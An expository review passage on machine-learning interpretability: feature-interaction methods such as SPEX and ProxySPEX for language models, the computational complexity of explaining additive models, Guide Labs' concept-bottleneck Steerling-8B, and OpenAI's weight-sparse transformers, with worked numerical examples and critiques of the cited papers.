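- **Speed.** It took 1.4 to 15 times as long as a general-purpose version of SHAP. For a random forest, it needed about 10 seconds per prediction, compared with half a second for TreeSHAP.
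- **Identifying the partner.** A label shows that something amplifies smoking but not that BMI does. Finding the partner requires a separate calculation for pairs.

The taxonomy is more useful than the method used to assign its labels. Using only the signs and sizes of k-SII values, Oh correctly identified how a feature acted about half the time, and never distinguished redundant from gated features. The new method was right 86 to 88 percent of the time. But applying the same labels to k-SII values, together with the effects of the other features, was right 84 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the exact rule.

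The labels also depend on the threshold for relevance. Labels for fitted models matched those for the true functions in 95 percent of cases at the default threshold, but in only 60 to 70 percent at a tenth of that value. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees usually relied on the original, and the copy was labelled inactive in 72 percent of cases. The label correctly describes the model, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the copy contains no useful information. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand predictions.

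### Finding interactions in language models

A language model's input can contain hundreds of words, and their effects often depend on each other. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although both words are usually negative. The positive meaning comes from the pair, and hiding "never" makes the model's prediction negative.

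Researchers measure such effects by replacing some of the words with a mask and recording how the output changes. Each word is then a feature with two values, visible or hidden. If every word has an independent 50 percent chance of being visible, the functional ANOVA becomes a Fourier transform, which represents the output as a weighted sum of patterns that switch between +1 and −1. The original bus model's Fourier coefficients have absolute values of 14.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

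Combinations of features are hard to analyze because there are so many. A hundred words have about 10³⁰ subsets, and Kang and colleagues note that earlier interaction indices could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few words. It chooses which words to mask so that the Fourier coefficients fall into groups, and it can measure only the sum of each group. Since strong interactions are rare, many groups contain just one strong interaction. SPEX then changes the masks systematically, which flips the sign of an interaction's coefficient depending on which words it contains. The sequence of flips identifies those words, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message sent over a noisy line.

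With a hundred inputs and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this about tenfold by using another regularity, hierarchy. If a group of words has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. When they removed one word at a time from each of the strongest interactions, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80 percent of the time on average.

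ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the language model on the masked text, and trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs from the masks. It then uses an exact formula to convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions. Across four datasets, its explanations reproduced the models' outputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than explanations without interactions.

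Greedy trees can miss features that matter only in combination, so the method does worse when strong interactions lack strong subgroups. Butler and colleagues confirm this in simulations. Their evidence for hierarchy comes from a small text classifier and an image-caption model, so it is weak evidence about the largest language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) provides some support by finding that a small set of strong interactions dominates language models' predictions.

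Interactions can also explain errors that single-word scores do not. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, rewritten to have an obvious answer. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o mini answered it correctly only 8 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. This is only one example, but it tests the explanation by changing the words identified as the cause.

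The same approach works inside a model. Butler and colleagues switched off combinations of attention heads, the components that move information between words, in a Llama model answering history questions. Heads in the early layers contributed largely independently to the answers. Interactions became more important in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies features that a separate network extracts from a language model's internal activity. Their combined effects were closer to additive than those of comparable features chosen by rotating the same activity, but including interactions between pairs of features still improved predictions in all 18 settings tested.

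Sparsity makes interactions easier to find, but the result may still be hard to read. Two hundred coefficients for a single film review are far too many for most people, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than separate word scores. Randomly masking half the words in a review also produces text that hardly anyone would write, so the measured interactions may partly reflect how a model handles broken sentences.

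## Can explanations of a readable model always be computed?

SPEX needs thousands of runs of a language model to explain one prediction, because words can combine in so many ways. An additive model has no combinations to search through, but *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that only some explanations of it are quick to compute. Whether an explanation is quick depends on the question it answers, the kind of function that handles each feature, and the values the features can take.

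### Questions about one decision

Suppose a lender's model starts at −2, adds points for four features and approves everyone whose total is at least 0. An applicant with no missed payments, a high income, a long-held job and her own home scores −2 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7.

| Feature | Points | This applicant | Most she could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | none +3, one −1, several −5 | +3 | 8 |
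| Income | high +4, middle +1, low −2 | +4 | 6 |
| Time in job | two years or more +1, less −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Housing | owns +1, rents −1 | +1 | 2 |

She might ask which facts about her guaranteed the approval. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. All four features together are trivially sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set is the most useful. She might also ask how few facts would have to change for the lender to reject her. A set of features is a *contrastive reason* if changing their values could flip the decision, and again the smallest set is the most informative.

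Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. A regulator might instead ask whether a feature is *redundant*, meaning that changing it never alters the decision for anyone.

### Finding the smallest guarantee by sorting

The applicant can lose 7 points and still get the loan, but she could lose 18 if all four features changed. Holding her record of missed payments fixed leaves 10 points at risk, which is still too many. Holding her income fixed as well leaves only 4, so "no missed payments and a high income" guarantees approval, even for someone who rents and has just started a new job. No single feature is enough, because her payment record has the largest possible loss, and holding it fixed still leaves too many points at risk.

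The same method works for any number of features. The set of *k* features that gives the strongest guarantee is the one with the *k* largest possible losses. The algorithm sorts the losses and fixes features from the top of the list until the remaining losses together fit within the applicant's margin. Thirty features form about a billion sets, but the algorithm only has to compute and sort 30 losses. The sorted list also gives the smallest contrastive reason. Missed payments alone could lower the applicant's score by 8 points, so several missed payments would have led to a rejection.

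A simpler method starts with all the features and drops each one it safely can. If it starts with income, dropping it uses up 6 of the 7 points. The method then has to keep the other three features, because only 1 point is left and dropping any of them would risk at least 2 more. The result is a valid guarantee from which no feature can be dropped, but a shorter one exists.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean

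An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If it takes *n*² steps for *n* features, doubling the number of features quadruples the number of steps. Trying every set of features takes 2ⁿ steps, so each additional feature doubles that number.

*NP* is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. Checking a given choice is quick, although finding one that works may take a very long time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. *coNP* is the class of problems for which a "no" has a quick proof, such as a counterexample to a claimed guarantee. *#P* contains counting problems, such as how many choices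 satisfy the formula, and computer scientists generally expect its hardest problems to be harder still. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. All the hardness results below assume the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution.

These are the main results that Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz give. A *spline* is a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces.

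| Question | Few possible values, any component | Continuous inputs, splines | Continuous inputs, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Shapley values for a numerical prediction | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Shapley values for a yes/no decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
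| Is a feature redundant? | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

When a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all, whether the points come from a table, a spline or a neural network. When a feature is continuous, the program needs another way to find the minimum of each curve. For a cubic spline, it checks the ends of each piece and solves a quadratic equation to find where the slope is zero. Whole numbers from a very wide range give the same results as continuous inputs, except that redundancy becomes coNP-complete for splines too.

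Checking whether a feature is redundant is the one problem that continuous inputs can make easier. Suppose the lender adds half a point for existing customers. Without it, every total is a whole number, so half a point can never lift a rejected applicant to the threshold of 0. The feature is therefore redundant, even though it changes scores. Proving this in a large model requires showing that no combination of the other inputs gives a total just below the threshold. With splines and continuous inputs, the total can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, so any feature whose curve isn't flat changes somebody's decision, unless the model gives everyone the same answer.

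### Why a yes/no decision is harder to divide

If each value of a feature is equally common and the features are independent, missed payments contribute −1 point on average. The applicant's clean record is therefore worth 4 points more than average, whatever else is known about her, so its Shapley value for the score is 4. The formula in *Additive Models Explained* also divides by the number of features. This is a mistake, because the values would then not add up to the difference between her score and the average.

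Unlike the score, the approval decision involves interactions between features. Of the 36 possible kinds of applicant, 13 get a loan, or 36 percent. Among those with no missed payments, 75 percent do, so learning first that the applicant has missed no payments raises her chance of approval by 39 percentage points. Learning it after her income raises the chance from 58 to 100 percent, or 42 points, and learning it last adds 33 points. The approval threshold creates these interactions, and calculating the Shapley values now requires counting how many combinations of feature values pass it.

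### A curve whose lowest point is hard to find

Sorting works only if the program can compute each feature's largest possible loss. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that this number can be hard to compute for a neural network, even one with only one input.

The proof starts with a logical formula. A formula with 100 true/false variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and the binary digits of one whole number can encode any of them. The first layers of the network extract those digits by checking whether the number is at least 2⁹⁹, subtracting 2⁹⁹ if it is, and repeating the step with 2⁹⁸ and so on. The later layers evaluate the formula. If the output crosses zero only at numbers that satisfy the formula, finding out whether it ever crosses zero means finding out whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

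A less extreme curve can also cause trouble. Suppose the lender replaces the points for time in job with a neural network that reads the exact number of days. On a plot, the network's lowest output seems to be −1, but a narrow dip between two plotted points reaches −5. The applicant could then lose 6 points on this feature instead of 2, or 8 points including housing, so "no missed payments and a high income" no longer guarantees approval. The smallest sufficient reason now has three features.

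Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz put boosted trees, the components of an explainable boosting machine (EBM), in the same category as neural networks. This appears to be a mistake. Their proof treats the test "is *x* at least 2?" as though it revealed the twos digit of *x* in binary. But 4 passes the test, and its twos digit is 0 (4 is 100 in binary). A sum of trees that all use one feature is constant between the trees' thresholds, so a program can evaluate it once in each interval. A thousand trees with three thresholds each produce at most 3,001 levels. An EBM without feature pairs therefore belongs in the same category as the splines when computing sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons and numerical Shapley values.

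### How slow are typical cases?

Worst-case hardness means no method is fast on every model. A lender's model may still be easy to explain, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a logical puzzle.

The hard networks also have to be deep, since each additional digit requires more layers, but most neural additive models are not deep. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. In the design by Agarwal and colleagues with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, there can be at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 pieces. The minimum is at the end of one of them, so a computer can find it by checking them all.

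*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For each feature, the method uses the verifier to check whether the curve always stays above a certain value, and halves the range of uncertainty after each check. It stops once the order of the possible losses is clear, even if their exact sizes are not. It then uses a second binary search to find where to cut the sorted list.

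On breast cancer data, this took an average of 36 seconds and produced explanations with 4 features. Two versions of the method that drops features one at a time took more than ten minutes and kept more than 16 features. On FICO's home-loan data, the new explanations were also shorter, with 5.6 features compared with 15.6 and 9.5 for the two older versions, but they took about five minutes each, longer than either version.

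When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, each explanation took five to seven seconds. But the verifier could confirm only 31 percent of these explanations as sufficient on a credit dataset, and 25 percent on the FICO data. People usually read neural additive models from sampled plots, so this problem matters in practice as well as in theory. The verifier's guarantees are also narrower than the one in the loan example, because they cover only limited changes to the omitted features. A feature missing from such an explanation could still matter if it changed a lot.

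### Rounding and grouping

Designers can also avoid some of the hard cases by dividing continuous features into bands. Income, for example, then takes only a few values, which moves the model into the column of the table that is easiest for most questions. Many programs for additive models already do this.

Rounding the points in the loan model makes combinations easier to count. A program can process one feature at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. Thirty features with three values each have about 200 trillion combinations, but if every feature contributes a whole number from −5 to 5, there are only 301 possible totals, and the tally takes about 27,000 additions. With fifteen decimal places, nearly every combination could have its own total, and the tally would save little work. Computer scientists call such a method *pseudo-polynomial* because it is fast only when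 the numbers are coarse. When features have few values, it makes the Shapley values of a yes/no decision practical to compute, though they are exact only for the rounded model.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already shown this for linear classifiers. They also proved that an algorithm can approximate the count for a linear classifier to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, without rounding. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for neural networks in general.

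### Trees, linear models and ordinary networks

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model whose features are all yes/no. They wanted to know whether the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
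| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the combinations that give "yes" | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier to explain than the other two, and are usually harder. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain slow even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly, because solving them requires searching through sets of features and checking every way of completing each one. Using a finer measure of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues also found that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and an unproven assumption holds.

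Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier to explain in every respect. Counting is easy for a tree, because each combination of feature values ends at exactly one leaf and a program can add up the counts for the leaves. But the path to a leaf isn't always the shortest explanation. If a tree tests income and then approves everyone with a guarantor in both branches, the path mentions income even though having a guarantor is sufficient. Finding the shortest explanation for a tree's decision is NP-complete, but the path is still a valid explanation that a person can read.

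Additive structure makes a neural network much easier to analyse when each feature has few values. Every question that the first table lists as polynomial for such inputs is hard for an ordinary network. With continuous inputs, additive structure mainly helps in finding the smallest sufficient reason. The number of verifier calls this takes grows only in proportion to the size of an additive network, but may be exponential for an ordinary one.

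### Adding interactions back

Most of this gain can disappear when features interact. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as for an ordinary network, even if no term combines more than a fixed number of features. This is because a feature can appear in several terms, and its worst value for one term may be a good value for another. The total loss is then no longer the sum of the separate losses, so sorting no longer finds the smallest sufficient reason.

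The problem is manageable again if the terms form small, separate groups. If a model has one term for smoking and BMI and another for BMI and age, the three features form one group because both terms include BMI. The method finds the largest possible loss for each of the eight ways of freeing features in that group, and an optimisation program then chooses the smallest set across all the groups. A long chain of pairs would link every feature into one group, and the method would lose its advantage.

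Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, again letting features move only a short distance. Their explanations were the shortest on all nine and the fastest to compute on seven. On the FICO data, the explanations used 21 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two versions of the dropping method. Terms that combined up to four features made a model of bike-share demand slightly more accurate but made the search much harder to finish.

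For models with larger groups, they propose a stricter guarantee that allows a shared feature to take different values in different terms. Suppose one term is −2 when a feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another term is 3 when the feature is 0 and −2 when it is 1. Their sum is always 1, but the stricter guarantee must also hold for −2 − 2 = −4, which would require the feature to be 0 and 1 at once. Explanations that meet this guarantee are always valid, though they may include unnecessary features. These explanations were the shortest on only four of the nine datasets.

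Interactions are less of an obstacle to computing Shapley values if they follow a compact pattern. A Shapley value depends only on a feature's total contribution to sets of each size, not on its contribution to each set separately. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this by scaling all the other features up and down together and fitting a polynomial to the results. For 30 features, this takes 1,800 evaluations instead of about a billion. The results are exact only for a compressed copy of the model. If the copy's predictions for sets of known features are wrong by up to ε, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε.

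### A fast answer may still be hard to understand

Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a random forest with numerical predictions if the features are independent, because each tree's values can be computed in polynomial time and the forest's values are their averages. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz list this case as hard, which conflicts with their own argument that the calculation reduces to finding average predictions. Yet nobody can read the forest as a whole. Barceló and colleagues accept that computational complexity measures something different from human understanding, and present their results as a comparison with common beliefs about interpretability.

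An explanation that is quick to compute can still be too long to understand. A computer can sort 10,000 losses in an instant, but the smallest sufficient reason might still contain 3,000 features. Some of those features may be needed only because a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real person has, such as being 20 years old with 30 years in the same job.

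Even a short and exact explanation can mislead people about the world. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, warn that additive models can assign importance to *suppressor variables*, which carry no information about the outcome but help the model correct another feature. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from their weight in clothes and the weight of the clothes. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so for a given clothed weight, heavier clothes lower the prediction. This effect can be computed immediately and describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that people in heavier clothes tend to weigh less.

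## Can a language model be built to be explainable?

Unlike an additive model, a language model mixes its inputs from the first layer onwards, so nobody can plot its parts one at a time. Two recent projects tried to create readable parts during training instead of searching for them afterwards. Guide Labs trained a medium-sized model whose last step adds up named concepts. OpenAI trained much smaller models in which nearly all the connections are missing.

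### Why ordinary transformers have no readable parts

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a dense network recombines the numbers. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's weights and adding up the products. A higher score, or *logit*, becomes a higher probability.

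OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in a typical neural network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to have many unrelated functions. One possible reason is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, for example by using two neurons to represent three concepts.

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
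|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can distinguish the concepts from the two neurons together, but neither neuron has a meaning of its own. Neuron 1, for example, responds to all three concepts. A French text about football would give −1 and 0, the opposite of the values for legal language. This arrangement needs fewer neurons and works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but it makes the network very hard to interpret.

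Researchers can train a second network to separate the concepts again. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs objects that the concepts found this way may not be the ones the model uses, and cites evidence that the results change with the random numbers used to start the training.

### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Guide Labs' alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The company released it in early 2026 and published the full account in August. It is a *concept bottleneck* model, a design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. A bottleneck network for grading knee X-rays might first predict features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and then calculate the grade from those features alone. Developers need examples labelled with the concepts to train such a model, but no such labels existed for the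 huge amount of text a language model learns from.

Guide Labs therefore built Atlas, a system that labels text automatically. It started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million short chunks. An existing language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags describing features such as topic, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about catching rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "informational-guide" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

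Many tags meant nearly the same thing. Atlas grouped them by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and Atlas merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. Science accounts for 38 percent of them and medicine for 8 percent.

Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to any text, and ran it on about 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. In a test on new text, it assigned about eight concepts to each chunk. A language model rated the relevance of these assignments at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for concepts that came directly from the original tags. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 as a success because it means the concept is at least minimally present. Many of the labels that Steerling learned from are therefore only loosely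 relevant to their text.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs also tested the concepts on people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words unusually common in chunks with that label. If a word made up 0.2 percent of those chunks but 0.01 percent of all text, its *lift* was 20.

Nine people saw these word lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They suggested a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, a borderline one in 27 percent, and an incoherent or noisy list in 17 percent.

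In the next phase, eight people rated how well several possible names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Language models evidently name these word lists at least as well as people do. But this phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1 percent of the list. It also tested the labels on the text rather than testing Steerling, which could learn something different from what a label suggests.

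### Adding up the concepts

Steerling's *concept module* sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output weights. It splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε.

Here *k*ᵢ is a number from 0 to 1 showing how active named concept *i* is, and *K*ᵢ is a vector that represents the concept. The second sum covers about 101,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, which the model learns on its own during training. The residual ε is the part that neither sum captures. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token, so a reader has at most 160 concepts to examine per token instead of all 135,000.

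The score of a possible next token *y* is the hidden state multiplied by that token's output weights *W*ᵧ, so it splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + ε · *W*ᵧ.

Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers and that the model is completing "Add a little more …". The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has the vector (2, 0) and an activity of 0.9, "baking" has the vector (0, 1) and an activity of 0.5, and an unnamed concept has the vector (1, 1) and an activity of 0.2. The residual is (0.2, 0). The output weights are (1.5, 1) for "garlic" and (1, 1.5) for "butter". "Mediterranean cuisine" therefore contributes 0.9 × (2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1), or 2.7, to the score of "garlic". The scores are as follows.

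| | "garlic" | "butter" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean cuisine | 2.70 | 1.80 | +0.90 |
| Baking | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Score | 4.00 | 3.25 | +0.75 |

The model gives "garlic" about 2.1 times the probability of "butter", because *e* to the power of 0.75 is about 2.1. The last column explains this ratio better than the scores alone. Baking raises the score of "garlic" but raises that of "butter" even more, so it makes "garlic" less likely relative to "butter".

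This decomposition is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus the concepts. The parts would add up perfectly even if the concept vectors were random. The explanation is informative only if training makes the model's predictions depend mostly on the concepts rather than the residual, and keeps the concepts' meanings close to their names.

### Training the concepts to do the work

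Steerling is trained to predict text, as usual, but its training objective adds several penalties. One applies when the model predicts the wrong concepts for a chunk of text. The labels don't show which token expresses a concept, so training combines the predictions for each token into the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. If the model predicts "sarcasm" with probability 0.5 at each of two tokens, the probability for the chunk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Other penalties push the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, without duplicating them. Training also randomly removes some of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

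Early in training, the concept predictions are poor, so the module often uses the correct labels instead. This also helps prevent *leakage*, where a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The decomposition would still correctly show how much that concept affected the score, but a reader would misunderstand why.

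To check the concepts' meanings, Guide Labs listed the tokens whose scores each concept vector raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, and 3.81 afterwards. Most concepts therefore seem to push the model towards words that fit their names, though these ratings can't detect subtle leakage.

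Another of the company's measures, Steerling's average error of 0.002 in predicting concepts, is less informative. A typical chunk contains only about eight of the 33,732 concepts, so a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0023.

### Tracing an answer to the prompt and the training data

Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt affected an answer. Masking methods such as SPEX can give misleading results if the model wasn't trained on masked text. Steerling avoids this problem because it is a *diffusion* language model. Most language models are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling is instead trained to fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information.

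To score a word, Steerling's software moves gradually from the mask's vector to the word's vector and adds up the effect of each small step on the output. Training includes only the two ends of this path, never a token that is half mask and half word, although Guide Labs describes it as a path of states from training. The mask is still a better starting point than a vector of zeros.

The software searches the 11 billion chunks of training data for those most similar to the answer. This can help someone check a fact or find a possible source. Similarity doesn't show that the chunks caused the answer, and Guide Labs explicitly makes no such claim. The model might have given the same answer without a retrieved chunk in its training data.

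### What does the concept module cost?

Guide Labs tested whether explainability makes models less capable by training a series of small models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. Some were diffusion models and others were ordinary next-token predictors. In the smallest models, the concept module made up 89 percent of the roughly 10 million parameters. It makes up about 4 percent of Steerling and, with the same list of concepts, would make up less than 1 percent of a much larger model.

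The experiments show no sign that the module's penalty grows with scale, but they don't establish that the penalty is constant. Guide Labs concludes that it is small and fixed, and its online summary of the paper describes the models as improving with "the same slope", but the fitted slopes differ. Ten times as much computation reduced the prediction error of next-token models by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11 and 15 percent. Taken literally, these fits mean that the explainable models were catching up. Guide Labs attributes at least part of the difference to the smallest explainable models, which use most of their parameters for concepts.

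The company then used the small models to predict how Steerling would perform. Steerling's error was 2.72, compared with a prediction of 2.61, so it gave the correct tokens roughly 10 percent less probability than expected. Concepts contributed 88 percent of each score, slightly less than the 92 percent in one forecast. These predictions are fairly good, given that Steerling was trained with far more computation than the small models, but they were tested on only one large model.

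At full size, Guide Labs compared Steerling with other companies' models. These are average scores on its two sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

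Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average score is 11 percent below the mean of the other six models, which fits the company's claim that it performs within about 10 percent of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction tuning, its average is 26 percent below the mean of the other five. The gap after tuning matters more to most users, who want a model that answers questions.

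It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the concept module. The other models used more computation and different training data, and Guide Labs made mistakes unrelated to explainability, such as masking too many tokens late in training. The fairest test would be a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

In one smaller experiment, however, Guide Labs removed the residual so that every prediction had to pass entirely through the concepts. The model became so much less capable that the company put the residual back.

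### How much of Steerling can people read?

The concept module explains only the last step of the calculation. A reader can see that "Mediterranean cuisine" was active and raised the score of "garlic", but not how the transformer computed that activation. That computation happens in dozens of ordinary dense layers, which hold most of the parameters. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Under the coverage test of Merry and colleagues, the explanation would cover the concept module and the output weights but leave the rest of the network without annotations.

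Even in the last step, some of the prediction bypasses the named concepts. The 88 percent figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the garlic example, concepts account for 3.7 of the 4 points, or 92.5 percent, but named concepts account for only 80 percent. If the named and unnamed contributions were swapped, concepts would still account for 92.5 percent, but named concepts would account for only 12.5 percent. Guide Labs' main measure therefore doesn't show how much of a typical answer comes from concepts that people can read in words.

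People can name some of the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding concepts for British spelling, for the word "you" in six languages, and for broken Unicode characters. This is useful, but it is the same kind of investigation that the named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

Guide Labs claims more in its publicity than in its research paper. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but this description leaves out the residual and the unnamed concepts. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, having launched a platform based on Steerling in June 2026, initially by invitation (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

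A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The architecture partly answers this, because an active concept is a term in the sum, so changing it changes the score by a known amount. The objection is stronger if it is about what the concepts mean, since a concept can affect the score for reasons its label doesn't describe.

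If the concepts mean what their names suggest, people should be able to correct the model by changing how active those concepts are. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this in March on descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the cases written by doctors, Steerling recognised 47 of 132 hazards. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that kind of hazard and changed how active they were.

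| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen concepts raised to high but normal levels | 19 | 24 |
| Chosen concepts switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 |

Switching off concepts linked to hazards corrected some of Steerling's mistakes, though it should only have made the model miss more hazards. The changes seem to have disturbed the model more or less at random. Basu and colleagues wrongly describe all of Steerling's concepts as medical, but this doesn't affect these counts.

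The result is consistent with the exact decomposition, which only predicts how a change affects the score of one token. An answer contains many tokens, and each new one goes back through the whole transformer, where the decomposition doesn't apply. Guide Labs found a related problem in its own tests. After the main training run, about a third of the sampled concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. The company then trained the model further to respond to such changes, which improved the results, but the August paper doesn't repeat the medical test.

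### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI's approach simplifies the inside of the network without using labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. A neuron with so few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

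They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed without it.

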